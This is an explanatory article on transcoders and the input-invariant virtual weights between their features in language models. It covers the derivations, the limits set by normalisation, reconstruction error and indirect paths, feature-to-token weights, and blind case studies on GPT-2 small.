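# Input-invariant weights between transcoder features and the global analysis of language model circuits

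## What are features, transcoders and fixed connections?

A feature is a unit that is active on few pieces of text and ideally stands for one concept, such as Polish surnames. These features come from a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate one part of a language model. An input-invariant weight between two features is a fixed number that gives the direct effect of the first feature on the second, per unit of the first feature's activity. The number is the same for every prompt because the weights of the language model and the transcoder don't change after training. A complete table of these numbers would be something like a wiring diagram of the model.

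The subject is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute and how. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary.

### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that the model learned in training. This embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

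Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of a later one. How much a head draws on each earlier position (its attention pattern) depends on the text, but the linear map it applies to the information is fixed. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes that sum through a nonlinear function, and writes a multiple of its own fixed output direction back into the stream. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

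After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model assigns tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

The residual stream is a sum, so whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. A component in layer 3 can therefore affect one in layer 20 directly, with only addition in between, which is why a fixed connection between distant parts of a model is conceivable.

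### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Neurons are the obvious units for a wiring diagram, and they work fairly well in some networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in a particular orientation. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, including one that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Language models have the same problem. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

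Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, and so are the connections between them. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has neurons or a vector has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can give each feature one of these almost perpendicular directions, but an active feature then looks like a faint activation of many others. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because few features are then active at once and a nonlinear function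 can filter out small amounts of interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in small networks trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. The data were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. If they do, the units to connect are directions, most of which do not line up with any neuron, and packing many features into few dimensions both makes these directions hard to find and distorts the measured connections between them.

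### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder finds such directions. It rewrites an activation vector from inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector and penalises using many directions at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied one to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Anthropic's summary of the same title reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

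A sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation into features. A researcher can use it to see which features are present at one place in the network, but not how the network computed them. Suppose one autoencoder supplies features just before an MLP layer and another supplies features just after it. Each feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, so an earlier feature affects a later one through all those neurons and their separate nonlinear functions. Which neurons are active depends on the text, so the strength of the connection changes from one prompt to the next.

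*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses an example to explain why this matters. A researcher wants to know what makes a feature after an MLP layer fire. By altering earlier features on one prompt and watching the result, the researcher finds that a feature for Polish surnames is important for it. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would have done just as well on another prompt, or whether the Polish surnames feature fires on some prompts where the later feature doesn't. Without knowing this, the researcher can't tell whether the later feature is about Polish names, surnames in general, or something else that happened to coincide with a Polish name in that text. Testing more prompts helps only partly, because averaging over them obscures the information about each one, and the researcher still can't be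 certain about prompts outside the sample.

Their remedy was the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. For an input vector **x** it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each entry of **z** is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, the direction that it reads from the residual stream, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction that it writes when active. The two **b** terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

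$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1,$$

where the first term measures the error of the imitation, the second is the total activation, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity.

A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder only in its training target. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, while the transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of the MLP layer. The transcoder therefore imitates the layer's computation, and the nonlinear function in that computation sits inside each feature, between its encoder and its decoder. At a single token position, only the residual stream, which is additive, connects the decoder of one feature to the encoder of a later feature. The first feature's direct contribution to the second is therefore the first feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied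 by a number fixed by the trained weights.

We can use that number to answer the surname question without further prompts, at least for direct connections. We list the earlier features with the largest numbers and check whether a feature for English surnames is among them. Dunefsky and colleagues found a very similar case in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model. For one feature in layer 6, the two strongest fixed connections from the first layer's transcoder came from a feature for Eastern European surnames and a feature for English ones. They concluded that the layer 6 feature responds to surnames generally.

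Evidence from 2024 suggests that a transcoder's features are no less clear than an autoencoder's, and that its imitation is not much worse. In a test on Pythia-410M, an open research model, researchers judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which of the two each feature came from. They found 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also matched or beat autoencoders at preserving the model's predictions for a given sparsity, though limited computing power kept the researchers from tuning the autoencoders as fully as they might have. Two earlier groups had already proposed transcoders, under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", but had not explored them in detail.

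### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder covers one MLP layer, so an 18-layer model needs 18 of them, and a concept that persists through the model appears repeatedly as separate features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer 5, for example, is the sum of what the features of layers 1 to 5 write there. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported the first preliminary experiments in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on 18L, an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, and with up to 30 million on the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. CLTs shorten the chains of features.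 On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. However, the causal account that a CLT gives probably differs from the model's own mechanism, as Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024. In the Copenhagen case, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the CLT did not show.

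### Replacement models

Replacing all of a language model's MLP layers with transcoders produces a replacement model, whose attention layers run as before. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely it matches the original by comparing the two models' most likely next tokens on varied text. They kept only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so that trivial tokens would not inflate the score. With their largest CLT for 18L, the two models agreed in 50% of these cases. To study a single prompt, they therefore built a *local* replacement model, which adds a correction for the transcoders' error at each layer and position, and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values on that prompt. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but because the construction guarantees this match, it does not prove that the two models reach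 the output in the same way.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model processes one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error corrections and the candidate output tokens. Its edges are attributions, which measure how much one node contributes to another's input. With attention and normalisation held fixed, a feature's incoming edges add up to its whole input. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which 18L completes with "basketball", the graph has two main routes. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other leads from the player's name to basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph to its most influential part.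 *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, keeps the smallest subgraph that retains 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence.

### The aim of a map for all inputs

Researchers wanted a map that does not depend on the prompt before any of these tools existed. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that features joined by weights form circuits, and that algorithms can be read directly from the weights. Their best example was the curve detectors of InceptionV1. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are strongly positive along the line of the curve. When the researchers used this understanding to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, the result behaved much like the original.

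Transformers made this harder, because their components read from and write to a shared stream and seldom have weights directly connecting them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues observed that the connection between any two layers can be calculated by multiplying their weights together, and they called the results virtual weights. They worked mostly with models that had attention layers but no MLP layers, and described their lack of progress on MLPs as a major weakness. Transcoders extended this approach to MLPs in 2024, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) followed in 2025.

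Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research, which they call its North Star, as an object made of units that are interpretable everywhere, joined by interpretable edges that are valid everywhere. They concede that their own work falls short of this, since an attribution graph is valid only locally. Its attention patterns, scaling factors and error corrections all come from a single prompt, and a different prompt has a different graph. The virtual weights between features stay the same across prompts, and the paper examines them separately as global weights.

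Work on this aim has continued. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* restates the hope of reading a network like a computer program, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies CLTs to image models to read circuits straight from the weights. But two of the largest teams no longer make this aim their main focus. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's group had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the primary focus had long been to fully decompose models into interacting components.

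## How is the weight between two features computed?

The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Activity in the earlier feature raises the later feature's input if the virtual weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

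### Derivation for ordinary transcoders

The formula follows from two properties of the model. A feature's input is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, and the residual stream is itself a sum. Dunefsky and colleagues derived the formula for a model with one transcoder per MLP layer. Call the later feature the target, *t*, and write $\mathbf{e}_t$ for its encoder vector and $b_t$ for its bias. If the residual stream at some token is the vector **x**, the target's activation is

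$$a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_t).$$

The expression in brackets is the target's pre-activation. The derivation omits the bias because it is the same for every input. It also assumes that the target is active, because ReLU then passes its input through unchanged. That leaves $\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{x}$.

The vector **x** is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers at that position. The inner product is linear, so $\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{x}$ splits into one term for the embedding and one for each of those layers. The term for an MLP layer is the inner product of $\mathbf{e}_t$ with that layer's output.

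If the transcoder is accurate, we can put its output in place of the MLP layer's. This output is a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant offset. Write *s* for an earlier feature (the source), $a_s$ for its activation and $\mathbf{d}_s$ for its decoder vector. Then

$$\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}') \approx \sum_s a_s\,(\mathbf{d}_s\cdot\mathbf{e}_t) + \text{constant},$$

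where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the input to the earlier MLP layer. Each term of the sum is the attribution from one source to the target:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s V_{st}, \qquad V_{st} = \mathbf{d}_s\cdot\mathbf{e}_t.$$

Only $a_s$ depends on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each virtual weight is a sum of 768 products.

Multiplying the later transcoder's encoder matrix by the earlier one's decoder matrix gives all the virtual weights between the two layers' features. Elhage and colleagues used the same kind of product for whole layers, but here each entry describes a pair of features that a person may be able to interpret.

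### Why sparse autoencoders do not give fixed weights across an MLP layer

Between sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer, the strength of a connection changes from prompt to prompt. The formula for input-times-gradient, a standard estimate of how much one feature contributes to another, shows why. It multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the later feature changes when the earlier one changes slightly. With *z* for the earlier feature, *z′* for the later one and **y** for the activations of the MLP layer between them, the estimate is

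$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial \mathbf{y}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial z}.$$

The activation *z* depends on the prompt, as it does for transcoders. But Dunefsky and colleagues point out that here the gradient $\partial \mathbf{y}/\partial z$ also depends on the prompt, because it passes through the neurons' nonlinear functions.

The cause is easiest to see in an MLP layer with ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes on small changes in its input only when it is active, so it adds a fixed amount to the gradient when active and zero otherwise. Suppose only two neurons link our two features, and their fixed amounts are 2 and −1.5. The gradient is 2 on a prompt where only the first neuron is active, −1.5 where only the second is active, and 0.5 where both are. The earlier feature can therefore promote the later one on some prompts and suppress it on others.

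If we follow only the direct path between two transcoder features and treat normalisation as a constant, the gradient of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation is $\mathbf{d}_s\cdot\mathbf{e}_t$ on every prompt. Input-times-gradient then gives exactly the attribution derived above. Transcoders do not need a different attribution method, because their nonlinear functions are inside the features and not on the path between them.

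### Formula for cross-layer transcoders

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a separate decoder vector for each layer that it writes to. By the time a later feature reads the stream, several of these writes may have accumulated in it. The virtual weight therefore uses their sum. Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell},\ \mathbf{e}_t \Big\rangle,$$

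where the angle brackets denote an inner product, $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and target read, and $\mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ. The sum includes the source's own layer, because a CLT feature contributes to the MLP output there. It leaves out the target's layer, because the target reads the input to that layer's MLP, before the output exists.

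Suppose that the source is in layer 3 and the target in layer 6. The source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 count, and those for layer 6 and beyond do not. If the inner products of the three vectors with the target's encoder are 0.5, 0.8 and −0.2, the virtual weight is

$$0.5 + 0.8 - 0.2 = 1.1.$$

A source activation of 4 would then contribute 4.4 to the target's input. If the target had the same encoder vector but were in layer 5, the write to layer 5 would come too late to reach it, and the weight would be 1.3. A CLT feature thus has no single output direction, because its effect on a target depends on how many layers separate the two.

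The single number 1.1 also doesn't show that one of the three writes has the opposite sign from the other two. Finding the layer where a connection arises requires looking at the separate terms.

A direct connection in a CLT may represent several steps in the original model, as with the chain of Copenhagen features. In that example, the original MLP layers 4 and 5 may have computed their outputs from layer 3's output, while the CLT reproduces part of those outputs with a feature that reads at layer 3. A large virtual weight in a CLT is therefore a different kind of evidence about the original model than a large virtual weight between ordinary transcoders.

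A virtual weight covers only the residual-direct path, where the source and target are at the same token. An edge in an attribution graph can also include attention-direct paths, which depend on the prompt's attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge using a matrix, placed between the decoder and the encoder, that sums all the routes through attention heads and the residual stream. The route that bypasses the attention heads leaves the decoder vector unchanged, apart from normalisation, and contributes the virtual weight times the source's activation.

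### A fixed weight can have a varying effect

Whether a target feature fires depends on its total input, and the virtual weight describes only part of it. If a source feature has a virtual weight of 1.5 to the target and an activation of 4 on some prompt, it contributes 6 to the target's input. If the target has a bias of −5 and no other input, its pre-activation is 1 and it fires with an activation of 1.

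On a second prompt, the source's activation is again 4, but another feature contributes −3. The pre-activation is now 6 − 3 − 5 = −2, so the target is inactive. The virtual weight is still 1.5 and the source still contributes 6 to the target's input, but this contribution no longer affects the target's activation.

Even on the first prompt, the source's contribution differs from its effect on the target. The source contributes 6, but removing it would only lower the target's activation from 1 to 0, because the first 5 units cancel the bias. An attribution therefore does not measure how much the target would change if the source were absent.

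*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* distinguishes two ways to measure the effect of a connection on a target. The linearised estimate is the contribution itself if the target is active, and zero if it is not. On the second prompt, this estimate gives zero for the feature that contributed −3, although that feature is the only reason for the target's silence. The counterfactual estimate subtracts the connection's contribution from the pre-activation, applies the nonlinear function again, and compares the result with the original activation:

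$$\Delta a_t = a_t - f(h_t - a_s V_{st}),$$

where $h_t$ is the pre-activation and *f* the nonlinear function. For the source on the first prompt, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. For the inhibiting feature on the second prompt, it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which correctly records that the feature suppressed an activation of 1.

The paper uses the counterfactual estimate for connections into features. This estimate captures inhibition and avoids overestimating connections to barely active targets. But it no longer separates into a fixed weight and a source activation, because it depends on everything else that enters the target. This is a general limit on virtual weights, which are the same for every prompt because they leave out the target's nonlinear function. Measuring an effect after that function is applied requires information about the prompt.

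The threshold is fixed, however, and we can read it from the trained transcoder, like the virtual weight. For a ReLU feature, it is the bias with its sign reversed. Ameisen and colleagues instead use JumpReLU, a function that outputs zero for any input below a learned threshold and passes larger inputs through unchanged. A JumpReLU feature with no bias and a threshold of 5 would fire on the same inputs as the target above, but its activation on the first prompt would be 6 instead of 1. If a feature has both a bias and a JumpReLU threshold, the two together determine how much input it needs to fire, which *Characterizing interference weights* calls its effective threshold. A table of virtual weights is therefore easier to interpret with the thresholds beside it, because a weight of 1.5 is substantial for a feature that needs an input of 2 but minor for one that needs 50.

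### Normalisation

The derivation above treats the encoder as if it read the residual stream directly. In nearly all language models, a normalisation step comes first. The usual version is LayerNorm, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write as

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\boldsymbol{\gamma} + \boldsymbol{\beta}.$$

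Here μ is the mean of the entries of **x**, σ is their standard deviation, **γ** and **β** are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Another common version, RMSNorm, does not subtract the mean.

Most of this we can absorb into fixed weights. Multiplying by **γ** and subtracting the mean are linear operations, so we can apply them to the encoder vector once instead of applying them to every **x**. The vector **β** adds a constant, which we can include in the bias. If $\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_t$ is the adjusted encoder vector, the target's input becomes

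$$\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_t\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\sigma} + \text{constant}.$$

The division by σ remains, and σ varies with the prompt because it depends on the whole residual stream at that token. A source's actual contribution is therefore $a_s(\mathbf{d}_s\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_t)/\sigma$. Elhage and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that layer normalisation merges into neighbouring weights only up to a variable scaling.

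In the numerical example, we took σ to be 1. At a token where σ is 1.25, the source's contribution shrinks from 6 to 4.8. This is less than the 5 units needed to activate the target, so the target stays inactive even though the source's activation, the virtual weight and the bias are unchanged.

All the sources that reach a target through the residual stream at one token share the same σ, so σ doesn't change the signs or order of their contributions. A list of the features with the largest virtual weights to a given target is therefore valid whatever σ is. But σ matters when we compare a contribution with the target's threshold, or compare contributions at different tokens or layers.

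Researchers usually replace σ with a constant. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply by a scaling constant, which they estimate by comparing the length of the activation vector before and after normalisation. For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues instead use the values of σ on the prompt under study. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also treats LayerNorm as linear scaling when tracing transcoder circuits in image models, and builds a separate circuit for each image.

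Two results from Baroni and colleagues suggest that a single constant is a crude approximation of σ. In GPT-2 models, σ is consistently larger at the first token and at tokens that mark the end of a text. Replacing σ with its average in every normalisation layer at once also damaged the model irreparably. The researchers could remove the variable scaling only by replacing the layers one at a time and fine-tuning the model after each step. They did this for four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss of these models, which measures how badly they predict the next token, was about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model on a filtered version of the Pile, a standard text collection. Because σ is constant in such models, a fixed weight needs no correction for the token.

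The same study measured how far attributions with a frozen σ differ from the effect of removing a component. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, the researchers computed the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token, using the model's σ on that text. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recalculated σ and recorded how much the score changed. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two figures differed by an average of 49% of the typical size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the version without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

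These figures are for attention heads and output scores, so we can't apply the 49% to connections between transcoder features. But the small size of a single feature is no reason to assume the problem disappears. As a component gets smaller, its direct effect and the change in σ from removing it shrink in proportion.

The simplest case is a model built without normalisation. *Characterizing interference weights* uses a one-layer transformer of this kind, in which every path between two units is a fixed product of matrices. Even there, the effect of one unit on another depends on the prompt, because of attention patterns and feature thresholds.

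### Transcoder error

A transcoder's output never exactly equals that of the MLP layer, and the difference also enters the residual stream of the original model. If **ε** is this difference at some token, it adds $\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ to the target's input, before any normalisation. This amount changes from prompt to prompt, and no virtual weight describes it because no feature produced it.

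The reconstruction error can be sizeable. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% on 18L and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku for their largest CLTs. The error nodes in their attribution graphs have no inputs, so an explanation cannot be traced back past them. The study of the one-layer model adds the error back to the output scores as a correction for each token, but leaves it out of all its measurements of individual weights.

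Virtual weights therefore exactly describe connections in the replacement model, but they describe the original model only to the extent that the transcoders compute the same thing in the same way.

### Indirect paths

A source can also influence a target through features in the layers between them. Suppose feature A has a virtual weight of −1 to feature C. A also has a weight of 2 to an intermediate feature M, which has a weight of 1.5 to C. While M is active, each extra unit of A adds 2 to M's activation, which adds 3 to C's input. With the direct contribution of −1, the total is +2. If M stays inactive, the indirect path contributes nothing and the total is −1. A virtual weight can therefore have the opposite sign to the source's overall influence, depending on the prompt.

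The weight of an indirect path is the product of the virtual weights along it, here 2 × 1.5 = 3. Dunefsky and colleagues use this to trace circuits backwards. They start from one feature, find the earlier features that contribute most to it on a given prompt, and repeat the search from each of these, keeping only the strongest paths at every step. The products are fixed, like the weights, but each applies only while every intermediate feature on its path is active. Predicting the effect of A on C for an arbitrary prompt therefore requires knowing when M is active, which depends on M's threshold and all its other inputs.

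### The number of weights

Each virtual weight is trivial to compute, but there are very many of them. The ten million features of the largest CLT for 18L form $10^{14}$ ordered pairs. Only pairs whose source is in an earlier layer than their target have a virtual weight. This CLT has 17 layers with equal numbers of features, which leaves about 47% of the pairs, or 47 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they would take about 94 terabytes to store. The 30 million features of the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku form $9 \times 10^{14}$ ordered pairs.

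The number of weights is large even for small models. Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, this gives 24,576 features per layer and about 40 billion virtual weights between layers. The one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights* has 2.9 million parameters, and its table of fixed weights, which also includes tokens, positions and output scores, has about 331 million entries.

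The tables are computed from much smaller matrices and add no information to them. For two layers of GPT-2 small, an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix with 38 million numbers in total determine all 604 million virtual weights. A researcher therefore doesn't have to store the full table, and can find the inputs of one feature by taking the inner product of its encoder vector with each earlier feature's decoder vector, which is quick on ordinary hardware.

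Questions about the table as a whole are much harder. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider two ways to find out which virtual weights matter. One is to build the full matrices and optimise them on large amounts of data, and the other is to remove each weight in turn and measure the change in loss. They judge both intractable for all the weights of a large model. They also worry that dictionaries will eventually need billions of features. A dictionary of one billion features would give $10^{18}$ ordered pairs.

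The size of a weight does not indicate how often it is used, because almost any two features in different layers have a nonzero virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for 18L has an average of 88 active features per token. Those features form fewer than 4,000 pairs, so at any token almost all of the 47 trillion weights involve at least one inactive feature.

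## What can be read from a feature's links to tokens?

To interpret the weight between two features, we have to know what both features represent. At the network's input and output, weights link features to tokens, which are known pieces of text, so we only have to interpret the feature.

### De-embeddings and logit weights

A feature's de-embedding is the list of direct effects that each vocabulary token's embedding has on the feature. Each effect is an inner product, like the virtual weight between two features. If $\mathbf{w}_v$ is the embedding of token *v* and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder vector of feature *i*, the entry for that token is

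$$D_{iv} = \mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{e}_i.$$

Multiplying the embedding matrix by the encoder vector gives the feature's link to every token. GPT-2 small's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, so researchers usually look only at the highest entries. For one feature in the model's first transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues found "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" at the top. These are parts of European surnames, mostly Polish ones, which suggests that the feature fires on Polish surnames. The researchers reached this interpretation without running the model on any text.

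A feature's logit weights are the list of direct effects that it has on the score of each possible next token. With $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the feature's decoder vector and $\mathbf{u}_v$ for the unembedding vector of token *v*, they are

$$L_{iv} = \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_v.$$

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) displays the tokens with the highest and lowest values for each transcoder feature, which are the tokens that the feature directly promotes and suppresses. For a cross-layer transcoder, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the sum of all the feature's decoder vectors, because the unembedding comes after every layer that the feature writes to.

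An entry in the de-embedding is a token's whole direct contribution to the feature's input, apart from normalisation, because no activation scales the embedding. A logit weight is the feature's direct contribution to a token's score per unit of activation. Only the differences between a feature's logit weights matter, since adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model also normalises the residual stream before the unembedding. Researchers usually apply this normalisation to the decoder vector alone, which changes the size of the logit weights but not their order.

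The two lists can be about different things. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active in sentences about business competition and promotes words related to war. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The same study tested how well logit weights describe what a feature does. A language model wrote one set of descriptions from the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, and another, by the usual method, from the texts that activate the feature most. The researchers then amplified the feature while the model containing it was writing, and a judge model used only the description to try to pick the resulting texts out of three sets. For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model, the judge was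 right 56.5% of the time with descriptions based on logit weights and 49.2% with the usual ones, compared with 33% for guessing. The usual descriptions were better at predicting which inputs activate a feature, and descriptions that combined both kinds of information generally did best on both tests.

### The blind case studies

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether a researcher can work out what a feature responds to before seeing any text that activates it. They picked features at random from the layer 8 transcoder of GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers are numbered from zero. They could not see the text of any prompt, and referred to prompts and tokens only by their numbers in the dataset. They could still compute activations and circuits on these prompts and use any fixed weights, including de-embeddings. The rules were meant to prevent confirmation bias, since a researcher who has read the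 activating texts may look only for circuits that fit them and ignore false leads from a faulty method.

The researchers' main example is feature 355, which had an activation of 11.91 at token 37 of their chosen prompt. They traced the largest contributions to this activation backwards. Two came from first-layer features at the same token, and the top de-embedding entries of both were variants of the semicolon. A layer 6 feature also contributed, and its strongest fixed connections from the first layer came from the same two features. Token 37 was therefore probably a semicolon.

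Other contributions came from earlier tokens through attention heads. A first-layer feature at token 36 had years such as 1973 and 1971 at the top of its de-embedding, and another at token 31 had an opening parenthesis. The general surname feature in layer 6 was active at token 35. The pattern so far was an opening parenthesis, some unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. A second prompt showed a similar pattern, along with a feature for words such as "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in parenthetical citations.

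When they looked at the texts next, the strongest activations included the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", the first prompt they had analysed, and they found no unrelated examples. The reconstruction was slightly wrong, because the token directly before the year is a comma, not part of a surname, and the analysis never found a comma feature. The comma made little difference to the feature's activation, which was 12.5 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 on the same text without the comma. But when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activation was only about 4.9 with or without the comma.

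The study used both fixed weights and activations on the hidden prompts. The activations showed which features mattered and at which tokens, and the de-embeddings showed what those features meant. First-layer features mostly respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active reveals much of the prompt. In "restricted" studies, the researchers therefore banned all prompt-dependent information about the first layer. They could still look up which first-layer features had strong fixed connections to a later feature, but not whether those features were active.

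The paper's main text gives the number of studies as nine in one place and eight in another. The full list in its appendix has nine, two of them ordinary and seven restricted.

| Feature | Rules | Guess from circuits | Finding from activating texts | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Ordinary | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 235 | Ordinary | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
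| 1447 | Restricted | The word "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | Restricted | "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| 4911 | Restricted | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Restricted | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| 2725 | Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
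| 479 | Restricted | Phrases like "with a total estimated..." | Local context | Failure |
| 9030 | Restricted | Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

Five successes out of nine is encouraging, but some of the successes mean less than others. The "All" feature was easy, and the success on feature 6414 was a correct prediction by the researchers that they would not understand it. They also judged their own guesses, and all nine features came from one layer of a small model.

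Inferences from a feature's connections to tokens can be wrong. The strongest contribution to feature 235 came from a layer 7 feature with large fixed connections from first-layer features for "caught", "captured" and "catch". The researchers inferred that the feature would respond to synonyms, but it responded only to "caught". A positive connection from "captured" doesn't show that the word supplies enough input to activate the feature. The feature also distinguished between uses of "caught", with activations of 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders lost much of the original model's distinction between the two uses.

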